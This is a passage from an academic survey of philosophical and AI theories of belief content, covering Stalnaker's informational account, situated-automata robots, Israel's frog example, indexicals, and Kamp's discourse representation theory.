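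Stalnaker had given a similar definition in his book *Inquiry* (1984), which Jason Stanley, in *"Assertion" and Intentionality*, quotes and examines. An agent believes that p when it is in a state that meets two requirements:

- under optimal conditions, the agent is in that state only if p
- under optimal conditions, the agent is in that state because p, or because of something that entails p

A tree meets similar requirements without believing anything about its age. Stalnaker adds that beliefs guide action. Someone who believes that p is inclined to act in ways that would satisfy her desires if p and her other beliefs were true. Someone who desires that p is inclined to act in ways that would make p true if her beliefs were correct. Ann's state makes her take her bucket elsewhere, which is a good way to get water if her well is dry.

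Stalnaker's account makes content depend on the surroundings, so it can explain Twin Earth cases. It can also make content depend on other people's words, as in Burge's story about arthritis. Stalnaker borrows an example from Daniel Dennett, in which someone who has never heard of the town of Berdichev is told that Balzac was married there. People normally tell the truth, and the hearer would not have accepted the statement if nobody had made it, so his state tends to carry information about Berdichev. If his informant had used "Berdichev" as a name for Novokuznetsk, the same internal state would have been a belief about Novokuznetsk. The hearer need not have stored the sentence, since he might have used it to add a mark to a mental map.

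### Machines that carry information

Engineers arrived at a similar view while trying to build robots that could react quickly. Artificial intelligence researchers at the time usually stored formulas in a machine and had it deduce others from them, as in Konolige's model. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, proposed analysing a machine's knowledge as a relation between its state and the state of its environment over time. This is the *situated-automata* approach, where an automaton is a machine that moves between internal states according to fixed rules. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990), in *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*, a report for the US Air Force, favour this approach for the practical reason that a robot that has to respond continuously often can't derive facts from a database quickly enough, or keep the database consistent with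 a changing world.

In their theory, a *location* is a part of a system that can have different values, such as a memory register. A *world* is an entire history, which gives every location a value at every time. The designer starts with the worlds that are compatible with the laws of nature and any other fixed constraints. A proposition is then a set of pairs, each consisting of a world and a time, and the definition of information has two parts:

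- M(a, v) = the set of pairs (w, t) such that location a has value v in world w at time t
- when a has value v, it carries the information that p if and only if p is true at every pair in M(a, v)

Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, put the same idea more simply. They say a component of a system knows a fact if the fact holds in every possible state of the whole system in which the component has its current state.

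Suppose that a robot drops a stone down a well. It has one bit of memory, which a microphone sets to 1 if there is a splash and to 0 if there isn't. The well may or may not contain water, and there may or may not be a ledge that catches the stone. That gives four possible states of the world:

| State | Water in the well | Ledge in the way | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | 1 |
| B | yes | yes | 0 |
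| C | no | no | 0 |
| D | no | yes | 0 |

If the bit is 1, the world must be in state A, so the robot has the information that there is water and that no ledge is in the way. If the bit is 0, the world could be in state B, C or D. The well is dry in only two of these, so the robot has only the information that the well is dry or a ledge is in the way. Now suppose the robot works only in a district where no well has a ledge. States B and D are no longer possible, so a 0 carries the information that the well is dry, even though the robot hasn't changed.

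The robot doesn't store a formula about wells in either case. Rosenschein and Kaelbling point out that any value can carry information about a condition if it is systematically correlated with that condition, and that the same value can carry different information at different locations. A 0 in a register connected to the battery might carry the information that the battery is low. A state can also carry information that no message expresses. In an example from Fagin and colleagues, Alice sends Bob the message "Hello" over a line that may be down. If Bob receives it, he knows the line is up, though the message was not about the line. Alice doesn't know whether the line is up, because she can't tell whether the message arrived.

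Rosenschein and Kaelbling use the theory to build machines as well as to describe them. The designer writes down, in logical notation, how the environment behaves and what the values of each location should mean. A compiler does the deductions in advance and produces a circuit. At each tick of the clock, the circuit works out a new value from its old value v and its input u:

- new value = R(S(M(input, u) ∩ M(a, v)))

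The part in the inner brackets is what the input and the old value mean together. S turns this into what must be true one tick later, and R picks the value that best represents the result. If the inputs mean what the designer intended, a circuit that starts with a correct value will always have one, because each new value is correct if the last one was. In one of their examples, a register holds a lower limit on the age of someone called Fred. When two limits are available, the circuit keeps the higher one. If everyone aged 18 or over can vote, a limit of 18 also carries the information that Fred can vote. The circuit does all this in a fixed amount of time because it never has to search for a proof.

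On this view, goals are a kind of information too. If an agent has one overall goal N, then having another goal P means having the information that P implies N. In this sense, a robot built to fill a bucket could have the goal of lowering the bucket into the well without storing a plan. But this is too broad an account of intention. Filling the bucket and flooding the village also implies filling the bucket, so the robot would have the goal of doing both.

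### Knowing everything that follows

When its bit is 1, the robot has the information that there is water in the well, and so also the information that there is water in the well or oil in the lamp. The robot is logically omniscient for the same reason as an agent in a standard possible-worlds logic. Konolige used stored sentences to avoid this result. The robot even has the information that there is no greatest prime number, since this is true in every possible situation, and would have this information even if its bit were stuck at 0.

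Stalnaker's definition of belief has the same consequence. Suppose an agent believes p, and p entails q. Under optimal conditions, the agent is in its state only if p, and therefore only if q. It is in that state because of p or something that entails p, and either of these also entails q. So q meets both of the definition's requirements, and the agent believes q. All mathematical truths hold in the same possible worlds, so on this view, as Stanley observes, there is only one mathematical truth, and we all know it because we know that 0 = 0.

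Rosenschein and Kaelbling say that the unlimited consequences cause no problem, because the machine doesn't have to store a formula for each one. That is a fair answer to a worry about memory, but the machine may also be unable to use the information. Suppose the combination of a lock is always the smaller prime factor of the number on its door. A robot reads the number 8,051 and stores it. The combination is 83 in every possible situation in which the robot has stored that number, so the robot has the information that the combination is 83. It still can't open the lock unless it can factor 8,051. Fagin and colleagues accept that a machine can't answer questions on the basis of its knowledge in this sense. They intend the notion for a designer reasoning about the system from outside.

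The theory does allow one part of a machine to lack information that another part has. Suppose one register carries the information that a book is in room 1 or room 2, and another carries the information that it is not in room 2. Neither carries the information that the book is in room 1, but the two together do. Similarly, a person may believe two things in different contexts and never put them together, which is how Stalnaker explains why people miss some consequences of their beliefs. This explanation doesn't cover the lock example, because the robot already has everything it needs in one register.

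Stalnaker's other explanation is that people who seem ignorant of a necessary truth actually lack information about words or other representations. If O'Leary doesn't believe that a fortnight is a period of fourteen days, he presumably doesn't know what "fortnight" means. Stalnaker extends this to arithmetic by imagining English speakers who count in base eight, so that "ten" means eight and "one hundred" means sixty-four. A child there says "twenty-six times one hundred equals twenty-six hundred". In our notation, the child has said that 22 × 64 = 1,408, but it would be odd to report the belief that way, because the child knows how to multiply by "one hundred" and didn't need to do a harder calculation. Stalnaker concludes that simple arithmetical beliefs are partly about the numerals.

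Stalnaker treats "Hesperus is Phosphorus" similarly. Both names refer to the planet Venus, so on his view the proposition the sentence expresses is true in every possible world and carries no information. But if "Hesperus" had been a name for Mars, the same sentence would have been false. A person who accepts the sentence can therefore rule out worlds in which the two names refer to different planets. He calls what this person learns the *diagonal proposition*, which is true in a world if the sentence, as uttered in that world, is true there. It corresponds to the diagonal of the table for Oscar and his twin.

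Stanley replies that someone who learns that Hesperus is Phosphorus seems to learn about the world, not about language. Stalnaker answers that the two can't always be separated, because what a name refers to may depend on facts about the solar system. This is plausible for planets but less convincing for a mathematician who understands every word of a theorem and is still looking for the proof. To explain what she lacks, Stalnaker has to attribute to her beliefs about the structure of sentences or of her own internal representations, which brings structure back into the theory as something that beliefs are about.

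He has a further reason for thinking that content should not distinguish between propositions true in the same worlds. A person deciding what to do has to tell apart the ways the world might be, and how the person represents them doesn't matter for this purpose. Perry's supermarket example suggests otherwise, since his two thoughts about the mess were true in the same worlds but only one made him stop.

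Halpern and Pucella (2007), in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, compare four of the ways logicians avoid logical omniscience. One can list the sentences an agent believes, require the agent to be aware of a proposition, count only what some algorithm lets the agent work out, or add "impossible" worlds in which the laws of logic fail. All four can describe the same states of knowledge in some settings, but not in others, especially those that involve probability. Each adds something to the bare account of information. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would like a model in which some of an agent's information is hard to access, without assuming that the agent stores it as sentences, but he doubts there is a simple one.

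### How a state can be wrong

The robot can't have false information. Its information is whatever is true in every situation where its bit has its present value, and its actual situation is one of these. At Beth's well, where a ledge has caught the stone, the robot's bit is 0 and the world is in state B. Beth wrongly believes that her well is dry, but the robot has only the information that the well is dry or a ledge is in the way, which is true.

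One can allow for error by letting only normal conditions determine the bit's content. If wells normally have no ledges, the normal states are A and C, and a 0 represents the well as dry. The robot is then mistaken in state B, as Beth is. But if wells in the region normally contain water, with or without ledges, the normal states are A and B, and a 0 represents that a ledge is in the way. The same robot would then have a different false belief in state C, where there is neither water nor a ledge.

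A designer can decide which conditions are normal, but nobody did this for Ann. Stalnaker leaves it to empirical research to discover the right conditions for people and animals. The philosopher Barry Loewer, whom Stanley quotes, points out that a theory of this kind must describe normal conditions without mentioning beliefs or meanings. It would be circular to say that conditions are normal when Ann's beliefs about wells are true. Some philosophers base the standard on biology and ask what a state evolved to do. Without some such standard, the theory doesn't determine what a mistaken agent believes.

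Rosenschein and Kaelbling face a version of this problem because their proof that their circuits stay correct assumes reliable inputs. If the microphone might be dead, the bit could be 0 in any of the four states, and the robot could learn nothing about the well from a 0. The designer can leave broken microphones out of the set of possible worlds, but then the designer's description is wrong when the microphone breaks.

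One alternative is to let a state make a condition probable instead of certain. Suppose that one well in ten is dry and, independently, one in a hundred has a ledge. A 0 then makes it about 92% likely that the well is dry. If a camera shows a ledge, the probability falls back to 10%. In the original theory, a second sensor can only add to what the first one established, which allows engineers to design the parts of a machine separately. Rosenschein and Michal Irani found that this no longer works with probabilities, and required the designer to specify limits on how probable certain conditions are, given partial information about the machine's state. This makes the theory more realistic, but it still doesn't settle what counts as an error, because a state that makes something 92% likely is not mistaken when the unlikely thing happens.

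### Why leave out the sentences

Stalnaker argues that going back to sentences in the head to avoid these problems would make ordinary ascriptions of belief depend on facts that nobody has checked. Angus, for example, believes that Edinburgh is closer to Liverpool than to London. He says so when asked, and when he wants to visit one of the two cities and doesn't care which, he goes to Liverpool because the trip is shorter. If psychologists discovered that he stores the distances on a mental map, or in a code structured quite unlike English, they would not conclude that he had been wrong about what he believed.

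Those who believe in mental sentences can reply that Angus has the belief implicitly, because he would form the right sentence if someone asked him. They already need implicit beliefs to explain how people believe that no aardvark weighs more than an aircraft carrier, a sentence hardly anyone has stored. Stalnaker answers that Angus has to process the structure of the English question but may still look up the answer on his map, so he would never need to store a sentence with that structure.

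Another possibility is that belief ascriptions describe the sentences a person would be willing to assert. Stalnaker objects by imagining a species of Martians who hatch long after their parents have died and never meet another of their kind. They observe, experiment and form hypotheses, but have no use for speech. It would be strange to say they have no beliefs. They also miss some of the consequences of what they believe, so the way people express their beliefs can't fully explain why people miss consequences too.

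These examples make a good case that ascriptions are not reports of inner sentences, but they don't show that inner structure is unimportant for explaining what an agent does. Stalnaker allows that people may store some information in an internal language. If Angus uses a map, he may find it easy to compare distances and hard to recall which town he visited first, and no list of the information he has will show this.

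The computer scientist Munindar Singh gives a more practical defence in *Multiagent Systems* (1994). He calls a system intelligent if people need to attribute beliefs, intentions and similar states to it to understand or predict what it does. For example, someone might say that a cash machine "knows who I am" and doesn't want to pay out more than the account balance. Singh looks at agents from the outside, as a designer or analyst would, and leaves open how they represent their beliefs. In his example, a pilot asks an air-traffic controller for permission to land, and the controller asks a colleague whether a runway is free. The designer can specify what each of them must know and intend at each stage, and later replace one controller with a different program that meets the same requirements. A description of the program's internal sentences would have to change with every replacement.

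In the chapter *Intentions*, Singh accepts that his agents intend all the logical consequences of what they intend, though he knows that people don't. A patient may intend to have an operation without intending to spend a day in hospital, even if the operation entails it. But Singh attributes intentions from what an agent's possible actions bring about. Any action that achieves the operation also achieves the day in hospital, so he sees no principled way for an outside observer to separate the two. He adds that it can be reasonable to hold an artificial agent responsible for everything its choices entail, and that a theory without this feature can easily become too complicated to use.

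The argument is weaker than it looks, because what the patient would do in different circumstances is evidence of whether she is aiming at the operation or the bed. If the surgeon cancelled the operation but still offered her the bed, she would go home, and a designer could observe that without looking inside her head. The argument works better for propositions that are true in exactly the same circumstances, because no such test could distinguish them.

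Singh also reports two warnings from other computer scientists. Allen Newell thought that this way of describing agents was "radically incomplete" and could miss entire ranges of their behaviour. Robert Boyer recommended checking the proof of every result for improper reliance on agents accepting all the consequences of their attitudes, which means that a theorem would not be safe to use just because it followed from the theory. Singh concedes that assuming agents accept all these consequences "remains a shortcoming" for anyone trying to clarify what intentions are or to design real systems. The logic he had published with Asher a year earlier avoids this assumption by giving the content of an attitude an internal structure.

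## The view that content needs both: two frogs and two flies

If an agent's surroundings determine which things its beliefs are about, while its internal structure determines what it does next, a theory of belief has to explain how the two are related. David Israel proposed an answer in "The Role of Propositional Objects of Belief in Action", the appendix to Moore and Israel's report that describes the bomb in room EK268. Like Stalnaker and Rosenschein, Israel holds that a state carries information because of regularities in the world, and that it can do so without containing anything like a sentence. But he denies that this information explains what an agent does. He thinks we can explain that only if we know what type of state the agent is in and how states of that type are related to the world in general.

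Israel starts from the way people ordinarily explain rational action. An agent believes that P and wants Q, and these states cause it to do A, which will probably bring about Q if P is true. Philosophers usually put whole propositions in place of P and Q. Israel thinks this conflicts with two assumptions that people make about animals and engineers have to make about robots. The first is that members of a species act in roughly similar ways when they are in similar mental states. The second is that what those states make them do usually helps them get what they want, provided their beliefs are true.

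### Red hydrangeas

In Israel's example, two red hydrangeas stand side by side in a garden, and each is red because the soil it first grew in was rich in iron. (The colour of real hydrangeas depends mainly on aluminium and soil acidity, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Each plant's redness carries the information that its own original patch of soil was rich in iron, and the two patches are different. A gardener may have moved the plants since then, and the original soil may now be scattered over a wide area. Nobody could tell from a plant's petals which patch its colour indicates, because that depends on where the plant grew.

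Israel writes the regularity as a relation, which in slightly simplified notation is:

- h, t, c ⟦BEING RED⟧ Iron-rich(soil(h), youth(h))

If a hydrangea is red in certain circumstances, then the patch of soil where it first grew was rich in iron when the plant was young. Israel calls this relation the *meaning* of being red. The *content* of a particular plant's being red is the fact that its own original patch was rich in iron when it was young. The two plants' being red has the same meaning but different contents, just as two people who say "I am taller than you" use a sentence with one meaning to make different claims. Ann's and Beth's thoughts about their wells also share a meaning but differ in content.

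The relation holds only under normal conditions. In strange enough surroundings, a hydrangea might be red for some other reason. Israel therefore faces the same problem as Stalnaker of saying which conditions are normal, and he doesn't solve it.

### Kermit and Prince

A hydrangea does nothing with the information it carries. Israel is more interested in *control states*, which carry information and also help to cause behaviour. For example, a fly passing a frog produces a pattern on the frog's eyes that makes the frog turn its head and flick out its tongue. Philosophers dispute whether the pattern represents a fly, food or a small dark moving thing, but Israel takes it to represent a fly.

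The pattern also carries information about how far away the fly is, but according to Israel only the direction affects what the frog does. He therefore treats direction as the part of the state's meaning that matters for explaining the frog's behaviour. This lets him ignore much of the information in a state, whereas Rosenschein and Kaelbling's definition treats all of it alike.

Israel then imagines two hungry frogs, Kermit and Prince, in different places. A fly called Henry is buzzing to Kermit's right, and a fly called Dick is buzzing to Prince's right.

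| | Kermit | Prince |
|---|---|---|
| Type of visual state | V | V |
| Cause of the state | Henry | Dick |
| Content of the state | Henry is flying to Kermit's right | Dick is flying to Prince's right |
| Type of movement | T (turn right, flick out tongue) | T (turn right, flick out tongue) |
| Action | catching Henry | catching Dick |

The rule that connects the visual state with its content has the same form as the rule for hydrangeas:

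- c, l, a, o ⟦V⟧ o is flying to the right of a at l

Here a is the frog in the state, o is the object whose movement caused the state, and l is the place and time. In Kermit's circumstances a is Kermit and o is Henry, while in Prince's a is Prince and o is Dick. Any generalisation that covers both frogs has to be about the shared meaning, because a law about frogs that believe something about Henry would leave out Prince, who does the same thing for the same sort of reason.

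Israel treats the movement in the same way. Turning right and flicking out the tongue is a type of bodily movement, and which action it amounts to depends on the circumstances:

- a, l, c ⟦T⟧ a catches o just after l

The fly is part of the action but not of the movement, since a frog could move its head and tongue in the same way with no fly there. Israel compares this to computer science, where the meaning of a program is a relation between the states of a machine before and after the program runs. He credits John Perry with first applying the idea to bodily movement.

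Israel grants that part of this explanation is purely internal. One could describe the nerve firings by which V and hunger cause T without mentioning flies or places. Fodor could accept that much. But this description doesn't explain why the movement so often ends in a meal. To explain that, one has to combine the two rules and add that the fly that caused V is the fly on the end of the tongue.

The rule for V also resembles Fodor's narrow content, but Israel doesn't count the rule as content, so he avoids the objection that such a function doesn't represent anything. On his account, Kermit's state has content only once the circumstances supply a frog, a fly and a place.

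Desires also have both meanings and contents. Kermit's hunger means roughly "that I eat a fly", but Israel says that when Henry is in view, Kermit wants to eat that particular fly. Suppose that in the tenth of a second before Kermit's tongue moves, Henry drops to the ground and another fly, George, darts into his place. Kermit catches George and happily eats him. Israel concludes that the content of Kermit's desire is not satisfied, because it concerned Henry, although Kermit has no reason to care.

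This conclusion is less convincing than what Israel says about perception. A woman who goes to a station to meet her brother and hugs a stranger by mistake will keep looking once she notices, which is good evidence that she intended to meet one particular man. Kermit would behave the same after swallowing the wrong fly as after swallowing Henry. The only reason to say he wanted Henry is that Henry triggered the strike, but one could equally say he wanted a fly and Henry was the nearest.

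### Why a fixed content cannot guide a frog

Suppose a frog had a state whose content never varied with the circumstances. Its content might be that Henry is flying at a certain longitude and latitude at 10:30 a.m. Eastern time on May 31, 1986, in a direction fixed by the stars. V could have the same content for Kermit at that moment, but Israel argues that the unvarying state would still be useless to Kermit by itself. A frog on another continent could be in that state, as could Kermit a week later, with the same content. No single movement would be right in all these cases, just as no single action was right for everyone who believed that there was a bomb in Israel's room.

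Kermit needs a state that occurs when there is a fly to his right and makes him turn right, and V is such a state. Storing the content as a sentence wouldn't help, because the frog would still have to work out where it was, what time it was and which way it was facing before it could tell whether to turn left or right.

People have many beliefs with a fixed content, such as beliefs about dates and the positions of cities, and these beliefs affect what they do. Israel discusses such cases using maps. Suppose a visitor is in Palo Alto without knowing it and wants to walk to Mountain View. Her map marks Mountain View and a distinctive building, but not which way is north. She recognises the building in front of her, turns the map until it lines up with what she sees, and works out which way to walk. The map has the same content wherever she is, and it becomes useful once she has found her position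 on it. She can then form a state like the frog's, which represents Mountain View as straight ahead.

A frog could also benefit from a map. If Kermit lost sight of Henry near a red hydrangea, and flies tended to return to such plants, storing the plant's location would help him. Israel's argument therefore allows for states with fixed content, but an agent that uses them also needs states whose content depends on its own position.

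### What the state can leave out

The content of Kermit's state is that Henry is flying to Kermit's right at a certain place and time. But Israel says the state needs no part that stands for Kermit, because he is included in the content just by being the frog in that state. Similarly, the place and time are included because the state occurs there and then. Kermit needs no concept of himself, nor anything in his head that works like the word "here".

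"To the right" also depends on which way up the viewer is. Frogs are nearly always upright, so the state can leave this out as well. In space, where a frog's orientation would vary, the state would have to include it. Perry used the term *unarticulated constituents* for things that belong to the content of a thought or statement but don't correspond to any part of the thought or statement itself.

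Anchors can explain only part of the content of Kermit's state. An anchor links part of a state to a referent, so it can account for Henry, whose movement produced a particular part of the pattern on Kermit's eyes. It can't account for Kermit, because no part of the state stands for him. He is in the content because the whole state belongs to him. A theory that builds content only from the referents of parts would leave him out.

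Israel similarly argues that an agent can succeed without having a belief about every condition its success depends on. He borrows Perry's case of someone reaching for a glass of water. In much weaker gravity, the same movement might throw the water in the person's face. If every failure had to come from a false belief, every success would need a matching true one. Anyone who took a drink would then have to believe that gravity had its usual strength, but people who have never heard of gravity drink without difficulty.

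Differences between individuals needn't involve beliefs either. Suppose that frogs can judge distance, that Kermit's tongue reaches six inches and Prince's four, and that each frog's fly is five inches away. Prince misses, but we don't have to explain this by saying he falsely believes that his tongue is at least five inches long. If short-tongued frogs leaned forward an inch before striking, Prince could catch the fly without having any beliefs about his tongue.

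This works for facts that stay the same or that the agent can currently perceive. It doesn't work for the location of a hydrangea that is out of sight, so the agent has to store something in that case. Israel thinks whatever support there is for sentences in the head comes from situations like these. In simpler cases, a state can have significant parts without being a sentence. For example, a creature that can see Henry to the left of Dick may also be able to see Dick to the left of Henry, with the parts of its state that stand for the two flies swapped. Israel doesn't explain in detail how the creature stores what it can no longer see, so he leaves open whether that requires a language of thought.

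### From the meaning of words to states of mind

Israel took his notation, and much of his approach, from theories of language. The philosopher David Kaplan had studied *indexicals*, which are words like "I", "here" and "today", whose reference depends on who says them, where and when. Kaplan (1977), in *Demonstratives*, calls the meaning that such a word keeps from one speaker to the next its *character*. Two steps lead from a sentence to its truth value:

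- character + context of utterance = content
- content + possible world = truth value

An example in Kaplan's *On the Logic of Demonstratives* shows why he keeps the steps apart. Anyone who says "I am here now" says something true, but it isn't a necessary truth. Kaplan remarks that he could easily have been working in his garden instead. The context must first settle that "I" refers to Kaplan and "here" to his location. We can then ask whether he would have been at that location in some other possible world. Kaplan also suggested that we classify psychological states by character, rather than content, when we explain actions. Israel's notion of meaning plays the same role for the frog's visual state.

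Barwise and Perry (1983), in *Situations and Attitudes*, extended the idea from words to the rest of nature. They call an expression *efficient* if people can use it again and again, with the same meaning, to describe different situations. They define the meaning of "I am sitting" as a relation between an utterance u and a situation e:

- u ⟦I am sitting⟧ e if and only if there is a person a and a location l such that a is speaking at l in u and sitting at l in e

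A bear's footprint is efficient too. A fresh one always means that a bear passed recently, but the footprint by this tent means that a bear passed this tent. Barwise and Perry think living things depend on such patterns because no situation occurs twice. An animal can learn from experience only if different situations have something in common.

They describe an agent's state of mind with an *event-type*, which is like a description of a situation with blanks in it. An anchor is a function that fills the blanks with individuals, places or relations. Suppose that Joe sees Jackie, another dog, biting his dog Molly. One can describe what he sees as follows, where x and y are blanks:

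- event-type E: x is biting y, and x and y are dogs
- anchor f: f(x) = Jackie, f(y) = Molly

Barwise and Perry call the part of the description that uses E the *frame of mind*, and the part that links the blanks to things in the world the *setting*. Filling the blanks of E according to f gives the event Joe saw. The generalisation that children get upset when they see dogs being attacked applies to everyone in this frame of mind, whichever dogs they see. But Joe would have been in the same frame of mind if a dog called Bear had been biting Jackie, so we can't tell from E alone which dogs he saw.

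This division also helps explain the beliefs of people who don't realise that two things are one. The frame of mind of Quine's Ralph contains "x is a spy" and "y is not a spy", which are consistent. They can't both be true, but only because the world anchors x and y to the same man, Ortcutt. Barwise and Perry say that beliefs like these are internally coherent but externally incoherent. They give the same analysis of Saul Kripke's example of Pierre, who holds opposite opinions about whether London is pretty because he doesn't know that London is the city he calls "Londres".

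Oscar made the opposite mistake on Twin Earth when he treated two liquids as one. Barwise and Perry describe a cook who sees two men, Hans and Robin, come through her lunch queue and thinks they are one man who comes twice. If she forms a single concept from both, its blank is linked to two people. A function can't assign two values to one blank, so the setting provides no anchor. This identifies the error but leaves unclear what the cook believes when she thinks "he is handsome" and only one of the men is.

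Keeping a belief with the same content can require a change of internal state. At noon, Barwise and Perry's narrator sees a football on the lawn and believes that it is there now. If he stayed in the same state until evening, he would then believe that the ball was there that evening. To keep believing that it was there at noon, he has to change to a state suited to thinking about the past.

### Is there anything special about "I"?

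Perry used the supermarket example, among others, to argue that some indexicals are *essential*, because replacing them with a name or a description spoils the explanation of what someone does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) gives a version of another of his examples, in which a bear attacks a hiker named John while his companion David looks on. Both believe that the bear is attacking John, but John curls up into a ball and David runs for help. Unlike the two frogs, the hikers have a belief with the same content but are in different states, and they behave differently.

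In David Lewis's example, which is about ignorance instead of action, two gods know every proposition that is true in their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis concluded that what a person believes is, strictly, a property that she takes herself to have, such as living on the tallest mountain. Perry held that people believe propositions, but he distinguished those propositions from the states in which people believe them. Israel's distinction between content and meaning follows Perry.

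Barwise and Perry describe a man who reads a wanted poster on a post office wall and stays calm because he doesn't realise he is the person on it. He has two concepts of himself, and the one he got from the poster affects what he does only when he connects it with the other. He would be equally calm if the poster gave his name and he had forgotten it.

In *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject the idea that indexicals have a special role in action. They argue that Perry's examples only show what Frege had already shown with names. Lois Lane would stop looking for Superman if she learned that he was Clark Kent, and nobody concludes that "Clark Kent" is an essential name. They also argue that an agent could act on beliefs that contain no indexicals. John might believe that the bear is attacking John and that John will survive if John curls up. If he wants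 John to survive and is able to curl John up, he does it. David, with the same beliefs and desire, can't curl John up, but he can fetch help. Cappelen and Dever reply that insisting John must also believe "I am John" assumes what Perry was supposed to prove.

Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, answers by explaining what he meant in 1979, and maintains that there are essential indexicals in that sense. His account relies on ways of finding things out that normally give a person information about himself, and ways of acting that normally affect the person who acts. A shopper who looks down into the cart in front of him normally learns about his own cart, and if he reaches out, he normally moves a sack in his own cart. Perry could stop making a mess only once what he had learned about the messy shopper was connected with what he could do by reaching out. The word "I" expresses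 that connection for anyone who uses it correctly, whereas "John Perry" expresses it only for a John Perry who remembers his name.

Cappelen and Dever are right that the supermarket example alone doesn't separate "I" from a name. Their account of action could also work for a single agent. Kermit could have been built so that the thought "Kermit turns right" made him turn right, without a thought about himself as "I". But if Prince were built the same way, that thought would make Prince turn right too, whether or not there was a fly near him. To avoid this, each frog would need its own connection between its name and its muscles. Israel's assumption that members of a species are alike rules out such differences, so his argument is about how a whole species could work, not what any agent must be like.

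The argument is stronger for place, time and direction. Kermit's identity never changes, so a fixed connection between his name and his muscles would always work. But he moves around and time passes, so no fixed connection between "Henry is at this latitude and longitude at 10:30" and a turn to the right could work for long, even for one frog. He would need another state to keep track of where he was, when it was and which way he was facing, and the content of that state would have to depend on his circumstances.

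Ball raises a different doubt in *Can There Be Indexical Thoughts*, arguing that if thinking is computation on mental representations, as Fodor holds, there are two ways to understand what an indexical thought could be, and neither is tenable. This is a problem for anyone who thinks the mind contains a symbol that works like the word "I". It is less of a problem for Israel's frog example, because the frogs have no such symbol. Kermit's state is about Kermit because Kermit is the one in that state, and a computational theory can allow the same symbols to have different contents in different machines.

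## A logic of belief and intention with structure and anchors

Barwise and Perry described a frame of mind as a pattern with blanks that an anchor fills with things in the world. A logic of belief and intention based on this idea needs a precise language for the patterns and a definition of when they are true. *Discourse representation theory*, which the logician Hans Kamp introduced in 1981, provides both. Kamp developed it to explain how pronouns and tenses work, and it took about a decade to become an account of what agents believe and intend.

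### Placeholders for individuals

In the sentences "Pedro owns a donkey. It is grey," the word "it" can't simply refer to whatever "a donkey" refers to, because "a donkey" doesn't name a particular animal. To deny that Pedro owns a donkey is to say that he owns none, not that a certain donkey belongs to someone else. Logicians usually translate "a donkey" as a quantifier, "there is a donkey such that", but a quantifier normally has no effect beyond its own sentence, and "it" is in the next one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discourse Representation Theory* (2007) concludes from such examples that phrases like "a donkey" apparently neither refer nor quantify.

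On Kamp's account, a hearer builds up a mental representation as a conversation goes on. The phrase "a donkey" adds a placeholder to it, called a *discourse referent*, and a later "it" can pick up the same placeholder. The whole representation is a *discourse representation structure*, or DRS. Someone who hears "A farmer chased a donkey" forms this one:

- [x, y: farmer(x), donkey(y), chased(x, y)]

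The discourse referents stand before the colon and the conditions on them after it. If the speaker goes on "He caught it", the hearer links "he" to x and "it" to y, and adds a condition:

- [x, y: farmer(x), donkey(y), chased(x, y), caught(x, y)]

Formally, a DRS is a pair of sets, one of discourse referents and one of conditions. A condition can be simple, such as "donkey(y)" or "x = y", or it can contain other DRSs. If K and K′ are DRSs, then ¬K ("not K"), K ∨ K′ ("K or K′") and K ⇒ K′ ("if K, then K′") are conditions. "Every" has a similar condition.

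A *model* specifies which individuals there are and what properties and relations they have. An *embedding function* assigns some of these individuals to discourse referents, the placeholders in a DRS. Suppose that Pedro and Juan are farmers, Rosa and Luna are donkeys, and Pedro chased Rosa, but there was no other chasing. The function that assigns Pedro to x and Rosa to y satisfies all the conditions of the earlier DRS, so it *verifies* that DRS. A function that assigns Juan to x does not verify it, but the DRS is still true because a DRS is true in a model if at least one embedding function verifies it.

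The full definition also has to cover conditions that contain other DRSs. To extend an embedding function f to a DRS is to keep the assignments f already makes and add individuals for the new referents. In a given model:

- f verifies P(x, y) if and only if f(x) stands in the relation P to f(y)
- f verifies x = y if and only if f(x) and f(y) are the same individual
- f verifies ¬K if and only if no extension of f to K verifies K
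- f verifies K ∨ K′ if and only if some extension of f verifies K or K′
- f verifies K ⇒ K′ if and only if every extension of f that verifies K can be extended further to verify K′
- f verifies a DRS if and only if it verifies all the DRS's conditions
- a DRS is true if and only if some embedding function for its referents verifies it

The clause for "if" solves an old puzzle. "If Pedro owns a donkey, he beats it" means that he beats every donkey he owns, although "a donkey" usually suggests "some donkey". Its DRS is:

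- [x: Pedro(x), [y: donkey(y), owns(x, y)] ⇒ [: beats(x, y)]]

To verify this, we try each of Pedro's donkeys as the value of y. If he leaves even one alone, the sentence is false. As before, "a donkey" contributes only a placeholder, and the "every" comes from the clause for ⇒.

The clause for "not" explains why people don't say "Pedro doesn't own a donkey. It is grey." In the DRS for the first sentence, the placeholder for the donkey occurs only inside ¬K. An embedding function can verify the sentence without assigning anything to that placeholder, so "it" has nothing to refer to. Kamp didn't need a separate rule about pronouns to get this result, which is good evidence for the definition.

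### From conversations to states of mind

A DRS is useful for a theory of belief because it has a truth condition and could also be a structure in someone's head. Kamp originally claimed that pronouns could not be analysed without the mental structure. Other logicians refuted this by rewriting his basic theory so that a sentence's meaning is a relation between assignments of individuals to variables. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the claim still holds for some extensions of the theory, including its treatment of belief ascriptions. Even so, the linguists Bart Geurts and Emar Maier have both used DRSs to analyse such ascriptions while keeping a standard possible-worlds account of belief. The case for treating beliefs as structured therefore has to rest on facts about believers rather than on the analysis of pronouns.

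Kamp made that case in a 1990 essay on the structure of belief and other attitudes. He argued that the objects of thought can't simply be sets of worlds, because people don't notice everything that follows from what they believe. For example, someone looking out of the window may believe that it is raining without believing that if it is not raining, then 37 is not prime. Since 37 is prime, the two beliefs are true in exactly the same worlds. Their DRSs differ, because only the second contains a conditional and a condition about a number.

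Stored sentences would also distinguish these beliefs, but they don't specify how their symbols relate to the world. Kamp improves on this with a truth definition that relates each DRS to the worlds in which it is true, while the DRS's structure can still help explain how a person with limited time reasons. But the definition assumes that "donkey" applies to donkeys, so it doesn't explain how a state in someone's head came to have that meaning.

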